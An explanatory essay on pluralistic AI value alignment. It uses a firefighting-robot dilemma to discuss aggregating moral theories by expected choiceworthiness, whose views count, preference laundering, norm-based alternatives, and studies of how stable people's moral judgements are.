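# Learning People's Ethical Preferences for AI Agents That Act for Morally Divided Societies

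## Acting for people who disagree about morality

Pluralistic value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in ways that respect the differing moral views of the people it acts for. One proposal is to find out what each person considers morally right, combine those views, and use the result to guide the system. It draws on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individual rankings into one collective ranking, and on philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct.

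Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, illustrate the problem with a small firefighting robot that enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The robot comes to a hallway with a burning room on either side, and it can deal with only one of them. The left room holds a large stock of insulin, which is extremely hard to get during the blockade, and many diabetics may die without it. The right room holds an unconscious patient who will die unless the robot goes in.

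Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. If the blockade looks likely to last, a utilitarian sends the robot left, because the insulin will keep more people alive than the rescue would. Deontological theories judge acts by rules about what people must and must not do, and following a rule can be right even when breaking it would have better results. A deontologist who accepts a duty to help anyone in immediate danger sends the robot right. Both are large families of theories, and other utilitarians or deontologists might choose differently. But these two could agree on every fact about the fire and the blockade and still disagree about what the robot should do.

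### The trouble with a single theory

An engineer could settle the matter by programming the robot with one of the two theories. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that researchers who study how to build ethical machines have commonly done this.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues against building AI on a single moral doctrine. No current moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some situations or leaves too much undecided. Even if one of them were true and its supporters knew it, they would be unlikely to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, because reasonable people can hold conflicting beliefs about value, a point Gabriel takes from the political philosopher John Rawls.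 An agent built on one moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel warns that this could lead to forms of domination when the technology is powerful.

Szabo and colleagues conclude from Gabriel's article that a society may refuse to endorse an agent that follows a single moral theory. They offer no survey to support this prediction about public opinion, but Gabriel's objection does not depend on the prediction. A society might well tolerate a robot that imposed one group's morality on everyone, and the other groups would still have a complaint.

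The argument gives a reason to look for an alternative but does not show which one is best. Gabriel looks for principles that people of different convictions could accept as fair, such as human rights that are already widely accepted, or principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel also considers adding up people's ethical preferences, but finds the obstacles formidable. People's rankings are often inconsistent, and theorems in social choice theory show that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one must violate some condition that seems mild and reasonable.

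### Ethical and self-interested preferences

Anyone adding up people's preferences must first say which preferences to include. A diabetic in the blockaded country may want the robot to save the insulin but also believe that it ought to save the patient. The want is a self-interested preference, while the belief expresses an ethical preference, which ranks the options by what the person judges morally better.

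The economist John Harsanyi drew a distinction of this kind in 1955, between "subjective" and "ethical" preferences. A person who profits from an unequal distribution of income can morally disapprove of it, yet still prefer it and even fight to keep it. Harsanyi found such conduct regrettable but not contradictory. He held that ethical preferences had to be impartial, and defined them as the preferences a person would have if they had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position, with that person's circumstances and tastes.

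Kaneko and Nzitat (2007) explain in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi at first believed everyone who reasoned in this way would arrive at the same ethical preferences, which could then serve as the preferences of society. If he were right, the robot's designers would have no differing preferences to combine. Harsanyi later backed away from the claim under criticism from other economists. Kaneko and Nzitat assume that people's ethical preferences differ. In their model, each person forms an ethical ranking from beliefs about what everyone privately wants, and those beliefs may be false or cover only relatives and neighbours. A hypothetical outside observer who knows all the ethical rankings then combines them into a ranking for society.

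An AI agent that acts for a divided society is in roughly the same position as that observer, but it needs a broader notion of ethical preference than Harsanyi's. The deontologist who sends the robot into the right room may not have imagined being each of the diabetics in turn, but their judgement still counts as an ethical preference. Whether an agent should learn preferences at all is a separate question.

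### Scores and weights

The usual vocabulary for combining moral views comes from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its *choiceworthiness*. A moral theory may only rank the options. Some theories also support rough judgements of degree, such as that one act is slightly better than another and far better than a third. Numbers can then represent each act's choiceworthiness. A theory's weight is its *credence*, a number from 0 to 1.

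In the formal models of Szabo and Modgil, a moral theory *t* is simply a function that assigns a number *t*(*a*) to every available act *a*, and the credences *c*(*t*) of all the theories add up to 1. The best-known way to combine the scores is to multiply each by the credence of its theory and add up the products:

expected choiceworthiness of *a* = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*)

The agent then picks the act with the highest total. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. For the hospital, Szabo and Modgil stipulate the scores below and start from credences of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology.

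| Act | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room (insulin) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Right room (patient) | 0 | 3 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The robot goes right, although utilitarianism has the larger credence, because the deontological theory has higher stakes. A theory's stakes are the differences between the scores it gives to the acts. The deontological scores differ by three points and the utilitarian scores by one, so the robot would go left only if the credence of utilitarianism were above 0.75. With larger stakes, a theory could determine the result even with very little credence, which is called fanaticism.

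The arithmetic also requires a common scale, on which one utilitarian point and one deontological point stand for the same amount of moral importance. The hospital story doesn't provide one, so the 3 is an assumption. Szabo and Modgil also concede the more basic point that a list of numbers cannot properly represent a deontological theory, because it leaves out why an act is wrong.

### One person's doubt and a society's division

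The credence of 0.6 in the table can mean two different things.

MacAskill and colleagues use "credence" to mean one decision-maker's confidence in a moral theory. In their example, Alice has £20, which would buy either a meal at a pleasant restaurant or four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she must give the money away. If she is 60% confident in a theory that obliges her to give, her credence in that theory is 0.6.

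Szabo and colleagues use "credence" for the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Szabo and Modgil use it for the proportion of people who endorse the theory, and note in a footnote that it can also express an individual's confidence. In the social sense, utilitarianism can have a credence of 0.6 even if nobody has any doubts. For example, in a town of 100 people, 60 may be certain that utilitarianism is true and 40 certain that deontology is.

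The MEC formula fits both cases, for different reasons. For Alice, it gives an expected value, because it weights each theory's score by the chance that the theory is correct. For the town, it gives the average of the scores that the 100 residents' theories assign to an act, with each resident counted equally. Sixty residents are utilitarians and forty are deontologists, so the average is 0.6 times the utilitarian score plus 0.4 times the deontological score. These weights are shares of the population, so the average doesn't depend on how likely either theory is to be true.

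So a justification for Alice's use of the formula does not automatically carry over to the town. Alice can argue by analogy with ordinary risk that if it makes sense to maximise expected value when the facts are uncertain, it may also make sense when morality is uncertain. The town needs an argument about how to treat people who disagree, and Harsanyi's work offers material for one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain his central theorem in plain terms in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both evaluate risky prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It also assumes that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Under these assumptions, society's evaluation must follow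 a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

The probabilities in this theorem are about what will happen, not which moral theory is right. The theorem alone does not justify the robot's arithmetic. It deals with what is good for each individual, so applying it to people's moral views takes a further step. It also does not require equal weights, so counting each resident equally is an additional moral commitment, however natural it may seem.

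The two readings can also yield the same act but differ greatly in how many people agree with it. In a second town, all 100 residents are 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in deontology. With the scores in the table, the robot enters the right room in both towns. Every resident of the second town who accepts MEC would have made the same choice, but in the first town, where everyone is certain, 60 of the 100 residents believe that the robot did wrong.

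For the same reason, a developer cannot answer Gabriel's objection merely by admitting uncertainty about which moral theory is right. The developer could weight several theories by personal confidence in each and build the mixture into the robot. But other people may have different and equally reasonable levels of confidence in those theories, and as Gabriel notes, the developer would still have to persuade them. An agent that acts for a society therefore needs weights that come from that society.

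### From people's answers to the agent's actions

Szabo and Modgil describe a procedure in three steps for obtaining such weights and acting on them, a simplified version of a scheme that Noothigattu and colleagues published in 2019:

1. Elicit people's ethical preferences by asking them to judge simulated moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine experiment, a very large study published in 2018, did this with choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.
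2. Infer the function behind each person's answers. This step uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that work backwards from observed choices to the goals or rewards that would explain them.
3. Aggregate the functions into one, which becomes the agent's reward function, the numerical score that the agent tries to maximise.

To program the firefighting robot, researchers might ask the country's residents what it should do in a series of imaginary rescues. One resident keeps choosing whichever act saves the most lives, and another keeps choosing to save the person in immediate danger. The researchers infer a scoring function for each resident, combine the functions, and install the result in the robot before it enters a burning building. Models of moral uncertainty simplify the combining step by replacing the many individual functions with a few moral theories, each weighted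 by its share of support.

The third step is a case of *moral aggregation*, which here means combining different moral preferences or theories into one ranking of acts. Philosophers also use "aggregation" to mean adding up benefits to different people. Gabriel uses this second sense in describing rights as claims that "resist aggregation", so that many people's need for insulin might not outweigh one patient's claim to rescue.

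Szabo and Modgil focus on this last step and do not specify how each theory gets its exact scores. Szabo and colleagues do the same. Both papers consist of definitions, proofs and worked examples, and neither tests the whole procedure with real people.

The idea of an agent that learns "ethically informed preferences" comes from the conclusion of the paper by Szabo and colleagues. Most of the paper concerns an agent that acts for a society in which each individual advocates one moral theory. In the conclusion, they say that their results apply equally to a single person, who may also hold several moral views with different credences. They add that the results would be especially relevant where AI agents learn the ethically informed preferences of individual people. They do not define the phrase, but they refer back to a footnote in which they question whether individuals apply a single ethical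 perspective. There they write of learning an individual's "ethical preferences", so the two expressions seem to mean the same thing.

If individuals are divided within themselves, the agent has to combine views within each person as well as across people. Under MEC, the order makes no difference if everyone uses the same scores for each theory. Scoring the acts for each person and then averaging over people gives the same totals as averaging everyone's credences first. Under other rules, the order can matter. Suppose two people out of three have a credence of 0.6 in some theory and the third rejects it completely. The average credence is only 0.4, so the theory would win a majority vote among the people but would not have a majority of the pooled credence.

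## Deciding whose views count and which preferences to learn

Before anyone asks the residents of the blockaded country what the firefighting robot should do, someone has to decide which people to ask and what kind of answer to look for. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the decisions behind any such procedure into three groups. *Standing* is whose ethical views the designers include, *measurement* is how they identify those views, and *aggregation* is how they combine them into one view that can guide the system.

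Baum mainly argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI system. A population can vote on who may vote, but only after somebody has settled who takes part in that vote. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Likewise, an AI system that works out for itself whose views to count would still use a method its designers picked. Designers who think it unfair to impose their own ethics on everyone can therefore impose less of it by passing moral questions to the public, but they still have to answer some of those questions themselves.

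### Standing

Baum's example is a self-driving car that can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or more slowly, which saves energy and is better for almost everyone else. The choice matters, since one study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants, nobody outside it has standing.

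Suppose a town has 40 residents, 10 of whom regularly ride in such cars. Researchers ask all 40 which way of driving is morally better, and get these (invented) answers:

| People | Faster is better | Slower is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passengers | 7 | 3 |
| 30 other residents | 9 | 21 |
| All 40 | 16 | 24 |

If only the passengers have standing, the vote is 7 to 3 for the cars to drive fast. If everyone has standing, it is 24 to 16 for them to drive slowly. The result changes even though each person's preference, the question and the voting rule stay the same.

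Maximising expected choiceworthiness is just as sensitive to whose views count. In the burning hospital, the robot saved the patient because only 60% of the country were utilitarians, short of the 75% needed for it to save the insulin instead. If the designers had consulted only the hospital's doctors, and 80% of them were utilitarians, the robot would have saved the insulin.

Giving everyone standing requires deciding whom "everyone" includes, which is hard. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and young people's moral views differ from those of their elders on some subjects. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living and cannot answer questions. Cows cannot answer questions either, so somebody would have to answer for them, and somebody else would have to choose that proxy. Baum also considers AI systems sophisticated enough to deserve standing. Anyone could copy them in large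 numbers, so if each copy counted equally, the copies could outweigh all humans.

A being can matter morally without having a moral view to contribute. A newborn has no such view, though the unconscious patient in the hospital may. An agent that follows people's combined moral views protects newborns only as far as the people with standing care about them. Baum thinks excluding children may do little harm if their parents have standing, but worries more about future generations, because people tend to value distant events less than present ones.

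*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses an argument that people should have a say because they will probably not disadvantage themselves and so will end up better off. A common objection is that voters sometimes seem to act against their own interests. The argument also applies poorly to ethical preferences, because a person who sincerely answers a moral question is not trying to protect their own interests. Gabriel's objection to imposing one group's morality on others is a better reason to ask people for their moral views.

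### Screening for self-interest or for impartiality

People can answer the same survey with different preferences in mind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a survey in which most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up these answers is a sensible way to estimate how much people would enjoy the stories, but a poor way to find out whether the model should write them, given legal and moral considerations.

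Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, explains that people's actual preferences need correcting before they can be used to measure well-being or serve as moral preferences. Someone who wants a contaminated dose of insulin because they think it is clean will not benefit from getting it, so Adler measures well-being by what a person would prefer if they were rational, well informed and self-interested. Moral preferences must also be rational and well informed, but impartial rather than self-interested. Philosophers often call this kind of correction *laundering*.

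A diabetic nurse might want the robot to save the insulin because she needs some of it herself, worries about the other diabetics, and believes the blockade will last for months. If the blockade will end tomorrow, correcting her belief may change both what is good for her and what she judges right. If her belief is true, a self-interest screen keeps her own need for insulin and removes her worry about the others. An impartiality screen keeps her concern for everyone, including herself, but removes the extra weight she gives to her own survival.

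Correcting false beliefs is the least controversial of these changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard it as a partial solution, because more information does not help when a person's values change. Someone who has adopted a new way of life, or whose wishes have adapted to oppression, may be no better informed than before. Even at a single moment, people's preferences have several layers, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that it is unclear which should have authority.

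Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will hurry, while one that asks how she thinks she ought to drive will save fuel. Baum thinks one could argue that either method measures her "true" view. For an agent meant to learn ethical preferences, though, the case for asking is stronger, because her driving also reflects haste and habit.

### Would ideal advisors agree?

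Adler takes these conditions of rationality, information and impartiality from *ideal-advisor theories*, which identify moral facts with what people would prefer or approve of under ideal conditions. These theories belong to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. The theories are attractive because they allow that people can be wrong about morality while still tying moral facts to human motivation.

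The best-known versions define their advisors differently. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise normal. Peter Railton proposed that an act is wrong if people in general, with full information and equal concern for everyone affected, would disapprove of allowing it in their basic scheme of social cooperation. Michael Smith appeals to what fully rational people would all want done in a given situation.

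If such advisors always agreed, as Harsanyi once hoped people's ethical preferences would, an AI designer would not need to combine their preferences. Smith argues that they would agree because fully rational people have desires that they can justify to others. Suppose two advisors have the same information and reason equally well, but still want different things. Neither can regard their own preference as one that the other should find justified, so at least one of them is not fully rational.

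Adler replies that this works only if a justification is not allowed to refer to the person who gives it. One person can prefer Renaissance painting and another modern painting because each style fits the values that person grew up with. Each can know everything about the other's reasons and still disagree. Moral preferences can have the same structure. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes because equality fits her deepest values. She is impartial, and she is not irrational by the ordinary standard of coherent preferences.

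Smith can still insist that rationality demands more than coherence, and Adler accepts that this view is reasonable. But denying it is also reasonable, so designers have no good grounds for assuming that ideal advisors will agree. The likelihood of agreement also depends on the subject. It is hard to imagine any ideal advisor who would rather have 100,000 babies tortured than none. Adler finds it much easier to imagine them disagreeing about whether physical injury, loss of liberty or pain is the worst harm to inflict on a group. The choice between the patient and the insulin resembles this second case. Adler proves that when advisors can disagree widely enough, unanimity is the only way to combine their rankings that meets certain plausible conditions.

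An AI designer can ask for impartial and informed preferences without accepting any of these theories. But the reason for consulting people affects how much weight each of them should get. Adler gives all ideal advisors equal weight because their preferences *make* moral claims true. If their preferences were only evidence of some independent moral truth, people with special moral insight might deserve more weight. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between treating people who rate language models' answers as sources of evidence and treating them as authorities. Coyne recommends that developers split the ratings into dimensions and decide which role the raters have in each. For a society's moral views, treating residents as authorities is more natural, since the reason for consulting them was that nobody should impose a morality on them.

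### Who does the idealising?

Philosophers can describe an ideal advisor without finding out what one would say, but designers of a working system would need a procedure for finding out. Baum lists some of the choices they would face. They would have to decide whether people should reflect alone or deliberate in a group, when people have reflected enough, and what to do if their views still contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed guiding a superintelligent AI by humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what humanity would want if it knew and understood more, and he favours an imagined group whose members had "grown up farther together". Baum is less confident in groups because they can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members.

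Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar concluded from careful argument that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presents this as a case of idealisation making a moral view worse, but Benatar's supporters would presumably say that the reflection had worked. Anyone judging whether an idealising procedure has gone well therefore has to rely on their own moral views.

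If designers decide what people would want after further thought, they risk imposing their own views on everyone else. They might instead have the AI system predict this by modelling how people reason. Comparing the prediction with what people want now would not be enough to test it, because people's preferences may change with further thought. An AI system that informs people as well as learning from them also risks influencing their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they come to want.

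The people themselves are the remaining candidates. Researchers could give residents the relevant facts about the fire and the blockade, show them arguments from several sides, and ask them again. This is a much more modest idealisation, and people who have all the facts may still disagree. The researchers would choose the facts and arguments, but each resident could reject the conclusion.

### Counting the same interests twice

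In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different worry about *external* preferences, which concern what others get, as opposed to *personal* preferences, which concern what one gets oneself. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town adds up everyone's preferences, swimmers benefit from their own wish to swim and again from their admirers' wishes, while theatregoers, who have no such admirers, lose out. Robert Goodin argued in "Laundering Preferences" (1986) that society may filter out some preferences before combining the rest.

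Double counting would be easy to build into an AI agent by accident. In the hospital example, the weighted totals were 0.6 for saving the insulin and 1.2 for saving the patient. Suppose the designers also count everyone's interests directly, in the same units as the utilitarian theory. This adds 1 to the insulin's total and nothing to the patient's. The totals are now 1.6 and 1.2, so the robot saves the insulin. But the utilitarian residents had already taken everyone's interests into account. Counting those interests again has the same effect as raising the utilitarian share of the population from 60% to 80%.

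The designers can avoid this by not mixing the two kinds of input. If the agent combines only moral preferences, each resident's view enters once. A utilitarian's view already includes concern for the diabetics, and the agent doesn't add their interests again.

Dworkin also objected that counting external preferences makes the success of a person's own preferences depend on how much other people like or respect them. If an AI agent applied his distinction strictly, it would exclude nearly every moral preference about other people and have only personal interests to add up. But adding up personal interests is itself a moral doctrine, and the deontologists in the blockaded country reject it. So an agent meant to respect moral disagreement cannot exclude all external preferences. It can still apply Adler's impartiality condition, which would discount the wishes of a patient's friends who want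 the robot to save the patient merely out of friendship.

### Hateful preferences

Some residents might want the robot to let the patient die because the patient belongs to a despised minority. Baum considers denying standing to antisocial people, just as some democracies take the vote away from convicted felons. But this would also discard their views on every other subject, and somebody would have to decide who counts as antisocial. Baum notes that ideas about madness and mental illness have changed dramatically over time, so today's categories may be wrong too.

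Screening preferences is more precise than screening people. Under Harsanyi's test, the hateful residents would have to suppose that they had an equal chance of being the patient, which gives most of them a strong reason to drop the preference. The test may not persuade someone who sincerely believes that members of the minority matter less and would accept the same treatment if they turned out to be one of them. Designers still have good reason to reject that person's preference, but they would be relying on their own moral premise that everyone's life counts equally.

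Motives are also hard to detect. A resident who hates the patient and a utilitarian who wants to save the most lives may both choose the insulin. Researchers who record only their choices can't tell the two apart.

Designers could instead accept all the answers but restrict what the agent may do with them, for example by forbidding it to take anyone's ethnicity into account. They would not have to guess people's motives, and people could read and challenge the restriction in advance. Choosing the restriction is still a moral decision, but the already widely accepted human rights that Gabriel suggests are a reasonable place to start.

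Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest changing how developers combine people's judgements. If most of the people who rate a system's outputs are insensitive to certain kinds of discrimination, counting their judgements equally will produce a system that does harm. Developers could choose raters from the groups most exposed to the harm or, when disagreement is serious, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The second option would be risky for the hospital robot, because the strongest objection might come from the residents who hate the patient.

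Fixed protections also matter because a society's membership can change. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people might try to bias an AI system by altering society through fertility policy or even genocide. If the agent counts only the views of society's current members, a group that kills its opponents gains influence over the agent.

### Preferences or agreed norms?

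All of these corrections assume that preferences are the right thing to learn, which is a common assumption. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a record of what they prefer leaves out why. Two options may also be incomparable for a person, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. A scoring function must give each option a number, so it ranks options that the person did not. Rational choice theory also requires preferences to be consistent, but does not determine which are morally acceptable.

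Part of this critique targets systems that learn self-regarding preferences, or narrow judgements such as which of two answers better follows an instruction. Asking people directly for their ethical preferences avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't address incomparable options or missing reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper from a workshop on pluralistic alignment, goes further and argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so AI systems should not follow aggregated preferences at all.

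Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role. Self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should respect its user's values without manipulating them, and might refuse a request to harm someone else. The people with a stake in a system would negotiate its norms, ideally on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. The system would also have less to learn, because it would not need to infer a whole population's preferences.

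A firefighting robot might have the norm "rescue people before property". This norm would send the robot to the patient, and the residents could debate it before any fire broke out. But a utilitarian would want an exception for the insulin, which is not ordinary property. If the residents could not agree on one, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the robot follow whatever norm they *would* agree on under suitable conditions. Somebody would then have to work out that hypothetical agreement, which is much like working out what ideal advisors would prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest letting each party run its own system where doing so has little effect on others, but one robot in a hallway cannot act for both sides. The designers would still have to settle the question of standing by deciding who has enough of a stake to join the negotiation.

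The philosopher Cameron Pattison defends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people rate higher. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) argues that developers can make progress without a picture of perfect justice. They can collect judgements of better and worse, reduce obvious harms such as hate speech, and revise the model as new problems appear. A complete ideal might mislead them, because the option that looks closest to the ideal is not always the best one available. In a later article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison concludes that the supposed defects of preference-based methods, such as their lack of fixed principles and their continual updating, are strengths when people disagree.

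This is a good reply to anyone who thinks designers must settle the nature of justice before they ask people to compare two options. It gives less support to learning each person's moral theory and installing the combined result in a robot, because the robot may act only once, in a fire where nobody can correct its mistake. Pattison also says that an ideal of justice might become useful again in cross-cultural alignment, as a supplement to the step-by-step approach.

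The two sides are closer than they first appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want to use preferences as evidence of what people value, so the residents' answers about imaginary rescues could help them draft norms for the robot. If the residents then disagreed about which norms to adopt, they would need a way to settle it, such as a vote or a bargain, and both combine people's views. The two sides still disagree over whether the robot should try to maximise the combined result or follow rules that people have written with the help of that result.

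## Asking people what they think is right

Designers need to know what people think is right, whether they plan to combine the answers into a score or use them to draft norms. Researchers usually collect these answers through pairwise comparisons, which ask a person to choose between two options. The Moral Machine experiment, for example, varied details of dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as who the passengers and pedestrians were, to estimate how much each detail influenced people's choices.

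Comparisons can reveal trade-offs that people find hard to put into words. Most people could say that a firefighting robot should care about both saving many lives and helping someone in immediate danger, but few could say how many diabetics would have to be at risk before saving the insulin mattered more than saving the patient. Researchers can estimate that number by raising the number of diabetics from one question to the next.

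The answers also depend on what the question leaves out. In trolley dilemmas, a person can steer a runaway trolley away from five people and into one. According to Szabo and Modgil, people often object that they know nothing about the five or the one. A real situation may also offer options that the survey did not. People might judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, probably killing its passenger, rather than hit three pedestrians. Their answers wouldn't cover a tunnel wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian.

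The form of the question can also change the answer. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people. In some of them, people judged two acts: directly killing one person to save many others, and indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who rated the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who considered them together rated the indirect killing as worse. Researchers could therefore learn opposite ethical preferences depending on whether they use separate ratings or comparisons. Perhaps people find it easier to appreciate the number of lives saved when they can compare it with another number. Landy and colleagues think the reversals support the view that people sometimes construct moral judgements on the spot, to suit the task. The robot in the hallway has to weigh two rooms against each other, so a side-by-side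 comparison at least resembles its task.

### How often people change their answers

Most researchers ask each person a question only once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested whether people would give the same answer when asked again. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes.

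The researchers planned five sessions for each person, with up to three days between them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those people. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six cases came up in every session, twice each time, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that people would not recognise them. They then measured how stable each person's answers to a repeated case were:

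response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer ÷ times they saw the case

Someone who saw a case six times and chose the same patient five times has a stability of about 0.83, meaning they departed from their usual answer about 17% of the time. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most stable when one feature favoured one patient and the remaining seven favoured the other patient. They changed their answers more often when the trade-offs were more even. People who considered more features were also less stable, as were people who took longer to answer.

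The way people decided seemed to shift as well. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the same person's models agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

To see how much this matters for an AI system, the researchers split people at the median on both measures. Of these people, 147 had stable answers and stable models, and 153 were unstable on both. Neural networks trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both. A language model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it predicted every group worse. For the people unstable on both measures, predictions also got worse with time since training in three of the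 four tests. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's usual answers will be wrong whenever that person answers differently.

Some of the same researchers had already run a smaller version, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, before exclusions, and asked them about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each study repeated three cases that nearly everyone agreed on and three that divided people. In the second study, people gave their usual answer to the uncontroversial cases at least 99% of the time. Across both studies, they changed their answers to the controversial cases about 10–18% of the time. The two papers found effects of similar size, and the larger one shows that the effect was not limited to a few dozen people. Both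 used kidney cases, so neither shows how stable people's answers would be about fires or blockades.

The controversial cases also show that moral disagreement is more than random answering. Most people had a view, though they did not always answer consistently. In one case, 53% of the answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, that figure would have been around 60%.

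Even so, unstable answers can distort the weights that an agent uses for a whole society. Suppose 80% of the blockaded country's residents are utilitarians, above the 75% needed for the hospital robot to save the insulin. Researchers classify each resident by a single answer, and everyone gives their usual answer 85% of the time. The share of utilitarian answers is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71, so the robot saves the patient instead. Random changes in people's answers pull the measured result towards an even split, because the larger group has more members who can give an unusual answer. If the researchers ask everyone three times and keep each person's majority answer, and the random changes are independent of each other, the utilitarian share comes out at about 76% and the robot saves the insulin.

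### Reflection or noise?

Taking a person's majority answer makes sense if changes in their answers are noise. But if they changed their mind after reconsidering, the majority answer may be a view they no longer hold.

Keswani and colleagues found that people whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and started to ignore information, or they may have worked out what they cared about most. The doubly unstable people kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each. They may have been careless, or they may have judged each case separately without trying to be consistent. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone which explanations were right.

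Which answer an agent should use depends on why the person's answers changed. If the person has reflected, the agent should follow the latest answer. If the person got tired, an earlier one is probably better, and if the changes were random, the majority answer is a sensible choice. Someone who has not formed a view yet may need more cases or more time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Researchers could, for instance, show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. A person who can explain the change, for example by saying "I hadn't thought about the children," gives researchers a reason to use the later answer.

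The study lasted at most about two weeks, so it provides little evidence about how people's moral views change over years. An agent that learned from a survey once and then worked for a decade might be following views that people had long since given up.

### Asking for reasons

For a separate study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. They began with an open-ended question about which patient features should and should not count. They then asked each person to choose between the patients in three pairs and explain their choices.

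People can make the same choice for different reasons. In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose A because 10 years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". Another thought the other considerations cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer. A third chose B for the extra years of life. A survey that recorded only their choices would show the first two participants agreeing, but they would disagree about a patient who had a young child and had only just joined the list.

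People also used features in ways a researcher might not guess. Half of the 20 participants applied thresholds or something similar. For example, one cared whether a patient had any dependents but did not distinguish between one and two, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible for a child either way. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that patients on dialysis can typically expect to live. These habits matter when fitting a model to the answers.

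Four of the 20 people changed their minds during the conversation. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but came to see it as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. This looks much more like reflection than noise, and the researchers could tell only because they heard the reasoning. Six people said they were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

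Interviews also have weaknesses. People could say which features mattered more to them, but not by exactly how much. Many confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people reason in different ways, but not to estimate how common each way is. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

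### Preferences about a whole policy

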